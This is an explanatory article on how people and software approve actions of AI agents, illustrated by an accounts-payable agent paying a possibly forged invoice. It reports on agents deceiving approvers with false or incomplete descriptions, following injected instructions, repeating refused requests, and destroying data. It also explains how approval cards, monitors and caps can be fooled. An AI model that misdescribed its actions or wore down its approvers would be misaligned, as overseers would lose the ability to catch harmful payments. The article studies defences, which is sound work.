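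The accounts-payable agent is a strong candidate for approval on a separate device. It opens attachments from outside the company, it can start payments that may be hard to recover, and an auditor may later ask who approved them. But the phone has to stay outside the agent's control. If the manager mirrors its screen to the computer where the agent runs and can control the phone from there, the agent may be able to approve its own payments.

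## What the approver sees

Even on a separate phone, the finance manager decides from the text on the screen, which either the agent or the gateway can supply. If the gateway supplies the text, it generates it field by field from the request it is holding, so the manager reads the details that will go to the bank.

### Two cards for one invoice

Suppose the request to pay the 48,000-euro invoice contains a bank account that the company has never paid before. The invoice may be forged, or the supplier may really have changed banks. The two kinds of card could look like this:

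| | Card written by the agent | Card generated by the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | This month's invoice from our regular supplier | Pay 48,000.00 EUR to account ending 7702 |
| Payee | Our regular supplier | The supplier's name, as it stands in the request |
| Account | Not mentioned | The full account number |
| Warning | None | First payment to this account |
| Agent's explanation | The whole card | In a closed box marked as untrusted |

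The agent's card leaves out the account, perhaps because nothing prompted the agent to include it, though the amount and invoice details on the card may be correct. The gateway's card includes the account because the gateway lists every field. Few managers would recognise a long account number, so the warning probably helps more than the number does. The gateway can give that warning only if it keeps a record of past recipients.

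ASU, the gateway built by Kodathala and colleagues, lays out each approval card by fixed rules. The heading lists every recipient, account, web address and file path in the request, so that an extra recipient can't be hidden further down. Field names chosen by the agent appear in a separate section so that they aren't mistaken for the gateway's labels. The card marks invisible characters and shortens long values, which the approver can expand. It also states that the agent, not the gateway, supplied the claim that a user asked for the action.

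Most developers would have to write such rules themselves. In the audit of ten agent runtimes, those that pass along a call's details in structured form left the design of the card to the developer. Only OpenClaw's own card revealed invisible characters and limited the length of the text.

### When the agent's description is false

To measure how much it matters where the card's text comes from, Kodathala and colleagues replayed simulated office tasks from AgentDojo and inserted into each a harmful action, which the agent described as the step the user expected. The approver was a program that compared the card with the user's task. Across 609 combinations of task and harmful action, 54% of the harmful actions went through when the agent wrote the card, and 3% when the gateway did. In the banking tasks, the rate fell from 67% to zero.

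The remaining 3% never reached the approver because the policy allowed some actions, such as fetching a web page, without approval. The combinations reuse only 26 harmful tasks, so the plausible ranges are wide, from 42% to 65% for the agent's card and from 0% to 11% for the gateway's.

The 3% is also a best case, since no person compares every detail so thoroughly. In a separate set of scripted scenarios, the researchers used a simulated approver that read only the main details and sometimes missed a difference. False descriptions succeeded every time with the agent's card and 10% of the time with the gateway's, although the 10% depends on how often the researchers assumed the approver would miss a difference.

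The gateway's card did not protect a simulated approver that believed whatever the agent wrote. The harmful actions went through 54% of the time with either card, because the gateway's card still had a box containing the agent's explanation. Removing the box reduced the rate to 5%. A company could therefore leave the explanation off its payment cards and take the reason for a payment from the purchase order.

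Leaving out parts of the request also leads to more harmful approvals. Even when the agent's descriptions were honest, the approver that read only the main details approved 20% of harmful actions when the card showed only the payee and the amount, compared with 6% when it saw the full card. The harm was often in a field that the shorter card left out, such as the text of an email or an additional recipient.

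European payment law requires a bank to show two details, the payee and the amount. If the card identifies the payee only by name, it does not show the changed account on the invoice. The sample card in AP2's reference software has this gap. It shows the payee's name as the merchant wrote it, but the software checks the payee's identifier, so two different payees can look the same on the screen.

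*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) tested generated cards in a web browser, and its results support the case for them. Its design builds the card from the action the browser is about to carry out and refuses by default. Attack success fell from 78% to zero with all five language models the researchers tried as agents. The researchers built the test pages themselves, so this result covers only the attacks they thought of.

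### Fifteen language models as approvers

Some agents already send their requests to a model for approval, so Kodathala and colleagues also tested 15 language models from nine developers. Each model judged 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that contained something slightly unusual. For each request, the model received the user's original instruction and either the agent's description or the gateway's card.

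In one case the user asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent's email also went to an address the user had never mentioned. The agent's description left out the extra recipient, and all 15 models approved. When the card listed both recipients, all 15 refused.

Across the whole set, the models refused 30% of harmful requests when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown the card. Every model refused at least 90% with the card, while none refused more than 52% with the description. Removing the agent's explanation from the card changed at most two of any model's 34 decisions, which suggests that these models relied on the gateway's fields when they had them.

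The card was least effective when a plausible value replaced the one the user had asked for, such as an account number with two digits swapped. The models refused 88% of these requests. This category is closest to the invoice, but it contained only three requests.

The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when they read the card, but none when they read the agent's description. Much of this difference came from how the researchers built the test. To avoid using real content, they filled the body of each message or file with a marker such as "report placeholder", which appeared on the card but not in the description. A model that read the card therefore had reason to think the agent was about to send an empty report. The models gave the marker as the reason for 88 of the 103 refusals, and without those the rate would have been about 2%.

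The marker does not explain the 98% refusal rate for harmful requests. Only 81 of the 1,348 refusals mentioned it, and counting all 81 as misses would still leave a rate of 92%. However, real requests can contain similar distractions. A payment reference such as "TEST 2" might lead a careful approver to refuse a legitimate invoice.

### Commands and their effects

A card can show the exact request and still give the approver little information about what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and in 31 of them the approval prompt was uninformative. The prompts showed commands but not their effects on the files. For example, a short command that runs a setup script looks routine, but the approver is agreeing to everything in the script, which the prompt does not show.

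The deletion command at PocketOS had the same weakness. A payment is easier to display because its fields already show most of its effect. For deletions and software releases, someone has to program the gateway to look up details about what the request refers to, such as how many files a folder contains and whether customers depend on them.

### When earlier steps make a request harmful

Sometimes the approval request leaves out the information that matters. Suppose an employee asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to the outside auditor. The agent follows instructions planted in a supplier's note and copies the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for approval to send report.csv to the auditor.

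Nothing on a card for this request looks wrong. The company allows the agent to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. The request breaks the employee's instruction only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) calls this a cumulative authorization failure.

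Their remedy is a record of where data came from, kept by software that does not rely on the agent's account. Whenever the agent writes a file, the software notes everything the agent read to produce it. If the agent makes a new file *z* from inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, then

*L*(*z*) ⊇ *L*(*x*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*x*ₖ)

where *L* is the set of all the sources behind an item. In words, a file inherits the sources of everything that went into it. The rule is deliberately cautious, because the agent may have read the invoice rows without copying any of them. It means that a sensitive source stays on the record however many times the agent copies or renames the file.

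Before the agent sends anything, a monitor compares the sources of the attachment with the employee's instruction. It returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". It returns "unknown" when the record is incomplete, so that missing evidence is not treated as evidence of safety.

The same problem can arise with payments. On Monday an agent might change a supplier's bank details in the company's records because of an email, and on Thursday request payment to the account on file. A card that compares the request with the supplier record would then show a match. A gateway with its own payment history could still warn that the account is new, but only a record of sources would show the manager that the account number came from Monday's email.

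### The Cumulative Consent Ledger study

Hossain and colleagues built an approval card around this record, which they call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, and tested it on people. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave 20 of them each version of the card:

- The conventional card had a short description of the action.
- The next version added the exact details of the tool call.
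- The log version also quoted the user's original instruction and listed every earlier step in order of time.
- The ledger contained the same facts as the log but arranged them around the consequence. Above the buttons stood a statement such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", with links to the steps that supported it.

The ledger did not show whether the action broke the instruction, so the volunteers had to judge that themselves. Each made 12 decisions, for a total of 960, on tasks involving email, documents and purchasing. Half the actions were harmful.

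| | Conventional | With exact details | With log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload score | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

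Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The share of harmful requests they approved was 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the conventional card, and another 8.3 points lower with the ledger, which presented the log's facts in a different arrangement. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimate this second reduction at 7.9 points, but their 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Because the interval includes zero, the study does not establish that the arrangement itself prevented bad approvals.

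The evidence on speed is a little stronger. People using the ledger decided about five seconds faster than people reading the log, and the interval for that difference just excludes zero. Workload was about the same with the ledger and the log, and much higher with either than with the conventional card.

The ledger gave no advantage on requests whose harm depended on a chain of several steps, though it should have suited these best. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 with the log and 7 of 30 with the ledger. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to convey a consequence that passes through several files, and that such cases may need a small diagram.

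This is still some of the most useful evidence about approval cards, because people made the decisions. However, they were volunteers judging invented tasks, and half of the requests they saw were harmful. A finance manager knows the suppliers but rarely receives a bad invoice, so it is hard to predict how much of the improvement would carry over to real approvals.

### When the record is wrong or incomplete

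The volunteers always received correct statements. In a real system, the monitor has to work out each consequence, and the card would present any mistake as fact. Hossain and colleagues therefore tested the monitor separately, without participants.

It flagged 107 of 120 harmful requests, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. Among 120 harmless requests, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" for two. It was better at recognising harm visible in the request itself (38 of 40) than harm that had built up over earlier steps (69 of 80).

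Removing parts of the monitor shows how much the record of sources contributes. The monitor caught 48 of the 80 cumulative cases without the links between files and their sources, 16 with no memory of earlier steps, and 51 with part of the record missing. Agents often use outside services that keep no such record, so an ordinary company's record will probably have gaps.

The monitor can also block requests without asking anyone. This cut the number of runs in which one agent carried out a harmful action from 52 of 120 to 6, while the number of harmless tasks completed fell from 104 to 100. Hossain and colleagues suggest that software block clear violations and send "unknown" cases to a person, with a note of what is missing.

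People may also trust a well-organised card too much. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that linked an agent's answer to highlighted passages and screenshots. According to Hossain and colleagues, the interface helped people find errors faster but increased their false confidence. They conclude that each statement on a card should lead to evidence the approver can open, but they have not yet tested whether approvers would notice a wrong statement.

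### What MCP leaves to the client

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which has a feature for asking users questions, called *elicitation*. In MCP, a *server* offers tools, such as a payment service, and a *client* is the software that connects the agent to them and displays information to the user. The 28 July release (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lets a server respond to a tool call with a request for input. The client asks the user and then repeats the call with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this to ask users to confirm queries that would delete data.

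Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) describes a pause similar to an approval step, in which the server writes the question and the client decides how to display it. The client must make clear which server sent the question and must let the user decline or cancel. The specification recommends but does not require that the client make clear what is being requested and why, and it prescribes no particular screen.

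Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) takes the same approach to ordinary tool calls. It recommends but does not require that a person be able to refuse them, that clients ask before sensitive operations, and that users see a tool's inputs before it runs. It does require clients to distrust a server's description of how its tools behave unless they trust the server, so a server's description of a tool as harmless is not a sound reason to skip the card.

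Elicitation in MCP's Python kit passed Kodathala and colleagues' binding test because the server keeps the details of the call and nobody can change them after the user answers. But the server doesn't have to include those details in the question. When the researchers tested this, two payments of different amounts to different accounts produced identical questions, and both went through when the user accepted.

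That test used *form mode*, in which the client displays the question and collects the answer. For payments and other sensitive operations, the specification provides *URL mode*, which sends the user to a web page that the client and the model must not be able to inspect. A payment service could use that page to show a card generated from the request. Before opening the page, the client must show the user its full address and get their consent. An "accept" in this mode means only that the user agreed to open the page, so the server must find out separately whether they approved the payment.

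The server must also check that the person who opens the page is the user it created the request for. This prevents a colleague who is passed the link from completing the request by mistake. When a clerk is using the agent, elicitation alone therefore does not bring the invoice to the finance manager, and the company still needs a gateway that identifies the approver.

Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers, distinguishes elicitation from approval steps that the agent's own developer adds. It advises showing users exactly what an action will do, including all its arguments. In its sample code, the list of pending expenses uses zero as a placeholder for every amount, with a comment that the real figure would come from the workflow. A developer who copied the code unchanged would show the manager a heading of $0 above a description with the correct amount.

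An earlier proposal, *CHEQ* (2025), is stricter about the confirmation screen than MCP's elicitation specification. This Internet-Draft, submitted to the internet standards body IETF, requires that users be able to tell that the confirmation takes place outside the language model. The closest rule in MCP's specification requires the client to show which server is making the request.

### What a card must contain, and what it costs

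For the 48,000-euro invoice, these findings suggest a card with the following contents:

- The payee, account number, amount, currency and date, generated from the request that the gateway will execute.
- Any warning that the gateway can support from its own records, such as a first payment to this account, with the account the company last paid beside it.
- The purchase order or the original instruction, quoted exactly, so that the manager has something to compare with the request.
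- The source of the account number and of any other detail that changed, with a link to the evidence and a clear mark where evidence is missing.

The agent's explanation is optional. If the company includes it, it belongs in a closed box below everything else.

A card like this takes longer to read. In the Cumulative Consent Ledger study, the median decision took twice as long with the ledger as with the conventional card. At those speeds, a manager with 300 invoices a month would spend about two hours and 45 minutes on them instead of an hour and 20 minutes. The volunteers also refused more legitimate requests with the ledger, 17 of 120 compared with 10 with the conventional card. Each of these refusals would mean a late payment or a call to the supplier.

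These drawbacks are easier to accept for a payment that the company may never recover than for a routine bill. However, *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, found that commercial agents tend to offer AI safeguards as the only alternative to constant requests for approval, and that users cannot always control those safeguards. A company that wants the full card only for payments above 10,000 euros and for new accounts would probably have to write that rule into its own gateway.

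## Whether people catch bad requests at the pace agents work

Even a complete approval card protects the company only if the finance manager reads it and refuses when something is wrong. Three experiments from 2026 measured how often people refuse bad requests from agents, and the rates ranged from about one in seven to three in four. The experiments differed in their screens, the number of requests and the share of bad ones, so none of these rates applies directly to a manager reviewing a forged invoice.

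### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic published the lowest figure on 7 August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study, in which they approved or refused an agent's commands in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no harm.

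Each of the 1,053 testers saw one dangerous command, and 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode's classifier judged the same commands and blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic does not say how many different commands the testers saw.

People added very little to the classifier. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed. Subtraction gives 137 commands that both stopped and 110 that neither did. If the classifier had gone first and the same testers had then reviewed the 116 commands it allowed, the share of commands stopped would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

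Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester made only one of these decisions, so the two rates come from different people. Testers who click quickly also get through more prompts, so they may make up more of the later group. Even early in a session, testers approved about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue can't explain most of the misses.

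There are good reasons to doubt that the 13.6% applies elsewhere. Anthropic sells Claude Code and gains when agents run longer without stopping. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they lost nothing by making a mistake. The other prompts were for routine coding commands, where "approve" was nearly always the right answer. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in this experiment, and a reviewer can catch more bad commands by refusing more commands overall.

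### What users do with real prompts

Anthropic's usage data come from real use, but they are harder to interpret than results from an artificial setting. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which alone is weak evidence of carelessness. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected every dangerous command and no others would approve 99.9%.

When Claude presents a plan before starting work, users reject it 39% of the time. A rejected plan is not necessarily dangerous, since the user may just prefer another approach. But the figure suggests that people engage with questions about what the agent should do, even if they click through questions about single commands.

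Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their work or their caution. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary ones.

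### All three views in one experiment

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared approval of every action, automated review and rules set in advance. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, each supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant handled email, a trip to the airport and the tidying up afterwards. Of the 18 actions it proposed, 11 belonged to the assigned tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

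One group approved or refused every action. For the second, a language model had decided in advance which actions could run without the participant's approval. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Participants' own rules |
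|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when the participant was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time on decisions, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action, with a 95% interval from 8.1 to 32.1 points. They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers after random assignment ended, but excluding them gave a similar result.

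The figure for automated review reflects people's judgment more than the model's. The model sent all seven overreach actions to the participant, who approved nearly half of them. It also sent three of the eleven necessary actions. If it had blocked all ten, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also more than a quarter of the work the user wanted. A company can avoid blocking necessary work by sending uncertain requests to a person, but it then has to accept that person's error rate.

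### Why the rules did worst

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules (81%). Only the other 26 settled the decision in advance, with 16 set to "never" and 10 to "allow". The "ask" rules sent 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions to participants, who approved 133. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow", so participants had individually approved about 90% of the overreach actions that ran.

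This explains why the rules added little protection, but not why the group did worse than people who had no rules. The difference is partly due to selection, because participants who wrote "never" for private information did not see those requests again, which left the more permissive participants to answer them. But selection does not fully explain the gap. Even when the count includes overreach actions that a rule blocked, 60% ran in the rules group, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Participants who had written rules may have assumed that any request still reaching them was acceptable, but Yan's experiment cannot test that explanation.

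The participants also seemed reluctant to commit themselves. Every request for private information in the simulated day was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked those requests without blocking any legitimate ones. Yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", though they could not know what the assistant would request later. Participants also sometimes approved actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take. They did so in 24 of the 56 cases where an "ask" rule brought them such a request.

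The experiment is weak evidence against the standing limits a company might set for its suppliers. Its four categories had no amount, payee or period, so one rule had to cover both the airport taxi and the unwanted lounge pass. A limit of 48,000 euros a month to one account specifies all three, which settles the decision. The experiment is better evidence against broad categories that offer "ask" as a middle option that looks cautious. Participants felt equally in control in all three groups, so a company can't tell whether its managers' rules work from how confident the managers are.

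Some of the overreach was also fairly harmless. In the group that approved everything, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. No real money or data was at stake, and sessions lasted about 11 minutes, too short to show how people respond after weeks of prompts.

### Comparing the three experiments

| Experiment and screen | Bad requests each person saw | Bad requests refused |
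|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, command prompt | One in the whole session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional card | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, plain description, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ledger card | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

People refused bad requests least often where those requests were rarest. Rarity may explain this, since someone who has approved forty harmless commands expects the next one to be harmless too. But the experiments also differed in their screens, tasks and participants. Forged invoices are rare, like the dangerous command, but they are easier to understand, like the requests in the other experiments, because "pay 48,000 euros to this account" is clearer than a shell command. To separate these effects, researchers would have to vary the share of bad requests while keeping the card the same.

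### Why people stop reading

User reports suggest that many people deliberately pay less attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking. Uninformative prompts probably encouraged this by giving users little reason to read the next one. The reports are public complaints and security disclosures, so they can show how file damage happens but not how often.

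Strict controls can have the same effect. In one report, a user of the coding agent Cursor switched off its delete protection so the agent could clear duplicate files, and it later deleted 90% of the project. The user had no way to relax the protection for the duplicates alone.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of using an agent. Another described a three-hour deadline that left no time to read anything.

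These are self-reports, and they probably flatter the respondents. The survey is more useful for showing what makes people slow down. 76.6% said they check more carefully when a request is to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. If that is true in practice, a payment of 48,000 euros should get more attention than a routine command. A forged invoice from a regular supplier would get extra scrutiny for its size, but not for looking unexpected.

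The habit of approving also creates a problem for software that learns from its users. Yan suggests that an agent could notice repeated approvals and propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm, such as always allowing messages to one recipient. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of a preference. After twelve approved lease payments, the company could reasonably consider a standing limit, but the manager may not have checked the account number each time, so someone should compare it with the lease before signing the limit.

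### How many requests one person can judge

The number of reviewers a company needs depends on how many requests its agents send to people and how long each decision takes. If *N* agents each take *a* consequential actions an hour, a share *e* of those goes to a person, and a decision takes *t* seconds, the company needs

reviewers = *N* × *a* × *e* × *t* / 3,600

In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision with the ledger card took 33.2 seconds. One reviewer working at that pace can make 108 decisions an hour. If 500 agents each took 20 consequential actions an hour, they would take 10,000 in total.

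| Share sent to a person | Requests an hour | Reviewing time an hour | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 55 minutes | 1 |
| 5% | 500 | 4 hours 37 minutes | 5 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 92 hours | 93 |

One reviewer for 100 requests an hour is already too few in practice, because requests arrive unevenly and a queue forms whenever several come together. In the simplest standard queueing model, with random arrivals and varying decision times, a request would wait about six and a half minutes on average before the reviewer opened it. At 50 requests an hour, the average wait would be under half a minute. The company needs spare capacity, or the reviewer will feel pressed to hurry when requests pile up.

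The estimate of 108 decisions an hour is also optimistic because it uses the median time, and a few slow decisions can make the average much longer. If one request in ten also needs a five-minute call to a supplier, the average rises to 63 seconds and the reviewer can handle only 57 requests an hour. The volunteers' sessions lasted only about 20 minutes, so they don't show how fast people would work over a full day. With the conventional card, reviewers would make roughly twice as many decisions an hour but approve many more harmful requests.

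Sending fewer requests to people also means that more bad ones never reach them. If an automated reviewer forwards a share *s* of the bad requests to people, and they refuse a share *r* of those, the company stops *s* × *r* of the total. If *s* is 83%, the share of real overreach that auto mode's classifier caught in Anthropic's spring test, and *r* is 60%, the company stops only about half. People remove some false alarms, but they also approve bad requests that the software had correctly flagged.

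### What happened to code review

Software companies have already faced a similar problem with code review. A developer who wants to change a program submits a *pull request*, and a colleague normally checks it before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output with AI within a year. Ten months later they had nearly doubled it, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

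The number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated tools reviewed more pull requests than people did, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without comment. One would expect more of these approvals if reviewers had less time for each change, though they don't prove that nobody read the code.

The company did not undo more changes than before, and the rate of later fixes stayed flat. Automated review may have made up for the thinner human checks, or human checks may not have been preventing many of these failures before. He and colleagues studied only one company, which was unusually favourable to AI. Their result suggests that people can give each item less attention without an obvious rise in faults, at least where their organisation can reverse mistakes, which may not be possible after it pays a forged invoice.

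People who run many agents at once seem to review least. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use had a formal review by someone other than the author, a rate that hardly changed between early 2024 and mid-2026. For operators of fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% to below 30%. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

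### Asking less often

The most direct remedy is to reduce the number of actions that need a person's approval. A sandbox does this for coding agents by letting commands run inside it without approval. In accounts payable, an agent could read invoices, match them to orders and prepare payments without interrupting anyone, but have no means of sending money. The manager would then decide only whether to release the payments.

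Sandboxes are commonly too tight or too loose. When a tight sandbox blocks legitimate work, the software again prompts the user, this time for permission to run the failed command outside it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts 41 reports in which the sandbox was a poor fit of some kind. A loose sandbox gives the agent access to valuable things. Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion of a production database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to a sandbox that gave it write access to live systems during development.

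Another way to reduce the number of prompts is to hold all the changes and review them together. YoloFS, the file system built for the study of the 290 reports, keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. It also shows the agent what each command changed. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes were still awaiting the user's decision. In 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded as often as without YoloFS and needed fewer responses from the user.

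A company can treat payments similarly by having the agent prepare the month's invoices and the manager review them in one sitting. The manager is interrupted less often but still has to read every invoice. The review has to happen before the money is sent, and it can't protect information that the agent has already seen or sent. Waiting until the end can also let an early mistake affect later steps. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps rather than only the final result.

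One advantage of having people approve a plan is that they seem to read it. The manager could review a list of 40 suppliers, accounts and amounts before the agent prepares anything. But a plan protects the company only if software enforces it, because an agent may change its approach when it meets an obstacle, as the one at PocketOS did when its credentials failed. The gateway would have to compare each payment with the approved list and hold any that differ. The plan then becomes a set of standing limits, with the advantage that the manager approved specific payments rather than a general category.

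### Caps on pending requests

An agent may ask again after a refusal, perhaps because it treats the refusal as an obstacle to its task. ASU has a lockout after three refusals. By default, it also allows one pending card per session and three per user, merges identical requests, and accepts at most six calls a minute.

When Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver that sometimes missed a difference, repeated bad requests always succeeded eventually if ASU had no such limits. With the limits on, they still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time. The sample was small, with 20 trials for each setting, and the error rates were assumptions. But the reason for the result is general. If an approver wrongly accepts a bad request with probability *m* each time, the chance of at least one wrong approval in *k* attempts is

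1 − (1 − *m*)ᵏ

If *m* is 20%, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 20% with one attempt, 49% with three and 89% with ten. A cap lowers *k*, but three attempts are still too many for a payment of 48,000 euros.

The formula assumes that the approver starts afresh each time, but a company can prevent this. The gateway could attach a refusal to the invoice and show it on any later card for the same supplier and amount. It could also block further requests for that invoice until someone has called the supplier. Either measure gives the approver new information, whereas a cap only limits the number of chances to make a mistake.

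Caps can also delay legitimate requests. At the end of the month, a limit of three pending cards would hold up the fourth invoice until the manager dealt with one of the others. A company that reviews payments in batches would need a different limit, such as one on repeated requests for the same invoice.

### Planted test requests

A company can measure its own approvers with the method Anthropic used on its testers. The gateway would occasionally show the manager a false request, such as one from a familiar supplier with a changed account number, and record the answer. The gateway must be unable to execute the false request even if the manager approves it. The manager should know that these tests happen, but not when.

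The result would be more relevant than any published figure, because it would come from the company's own staff, cards and suppliers. But it would take time to become reliable. After a year of weekly tests, a manager who caught 40 of 50 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 67% to 89%. Tests also make bad requests more common, which might keep the manager looking for them, though none of the experiments above tested that effect.

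Badly designed tests could do harm. If the false invoices have a recognisable style, the manager will learn to spot the tests rather than real fraud. The manager might also mistake a real forgery for another test and refuse it without reporting it, so the gateway should reveal each test as soon as the manager has answered. If the company punishes people for their results, they will probably refuse more legitimate invoices.

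### Rare requests for large amounts

Most of the evidence on fatigue comes from coding agents that ask for approval many times an hour. A finance manager who receives one request a day, for a payment above 10,000 euros, has plenty of time to check it. The decline after 50 prompts, the queue and the doubled load on code reviewers therefore have little bearing on that manager, unless the same person also approves hundreds of smaller requests on the same screen. The company could separate the large payments by giving them their own queue or a different approver.

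The rarity of bad requests matters even when a manager reviews few requests. If one large invoice in a thousand is forged, a manager who sees 250 a year will see a forged one about once every four years. The testers' figure of 17% early in their sessions suggests that fresh attention alone may not be enough to catch it. A warning about a new account, or a required call to the supplier, shows the manager where to look without relying on general alertness.

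Even poor review can be worth the time when the amounts are large. Suppose again that one request in a thousand is a forgery for 48,000 euros. A manager who catches only 13.6% of the forgeries saves the company an average of about 6.50 euros per request reviewed, which is more than half a minute of the manager's time costs. With a catch rate of 76%, the saving is about 36 euros, which would also pay for a longer check. For 50-euro requests, the saving is almost nothing, so automated review or a standing limit makes more sense.

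No experiment has measured finance staff who approve their own company's payments on a separate device. The experiments with real people used invented tasks and no real losses. A useful trial would randomly assign employees to different cards and workloads, follow them for months, and plant forgeries at a low rate. It would also have to count the legitimate invoices they refused, since an approver could catch every forgery by rejecting everything.

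## Who is answerable for an approved action

Suppose the company pays 48,000 euros that it did not owe and cannot recover it. The bank, the firm that supplied the agent and the company's own staff may disagree about who should bear the loss. Much depends on who or what released the payment. The finance manager may have approved the exact request on a phone. The payment may have fallen within the standing limit for the leased machinery, which had already been returned. Or an automated reviewer may have approved it without any employee seeing it.

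### When American law treats a payment as authorised

If the company banks in the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which all 50 states have adopted, covers its wire transfers and commercial payment orders. According to a law-firm alert on Mondaq, a bank and its customer may agree in advance on a security procedure. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, a payment order generally binds the customer, even if nobody with authority approved it.

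The company may therefore have the same claim against its bank however it approved the payment. The bank receives an order with valid credentials and cannot tell whether a manager approved it, a model did, or it fell within a limit. The approval affects the bank's liability only if the company and the bank have made it part of their agreed procedure. For example, if they had agreed that the bank must check the manager's signature on every payment above 10,000 euros, and the bank paid without it, the company would have a much stronger claim.

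Article 4A makes an exception for customers who can prove that the order did not come from anyone they had entrusted with payments, or from anyone who got in through their systems. This exception is unlikely to help a company that set up the agent to make payments. A customer that turns down a stronger procedure can also be left with the loss, as happened in the Eighth Circuit's 2014 case, where the customer had declined the bank's offer of dual control.

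Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from consumer accounts, can also treat a payment as authorised when the agent exceeded its instructions. If a shopper gives an agent their bank login and tells it to spend no more than $50, the law presumes that a $500 transfer was authorised. The shopper generally remains responsible until they tell the bank that the agent may no longer make transfers.

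Under Regulation Z, which covers consumer credit cards, a payment is authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct reasonably leads others to believe that someone may act for them, so it arguably covers an agent that exceeded its instructions. Cardholders can still dispute charges for goods they did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. In practice, the merchant bears that loss, not the card issuer.

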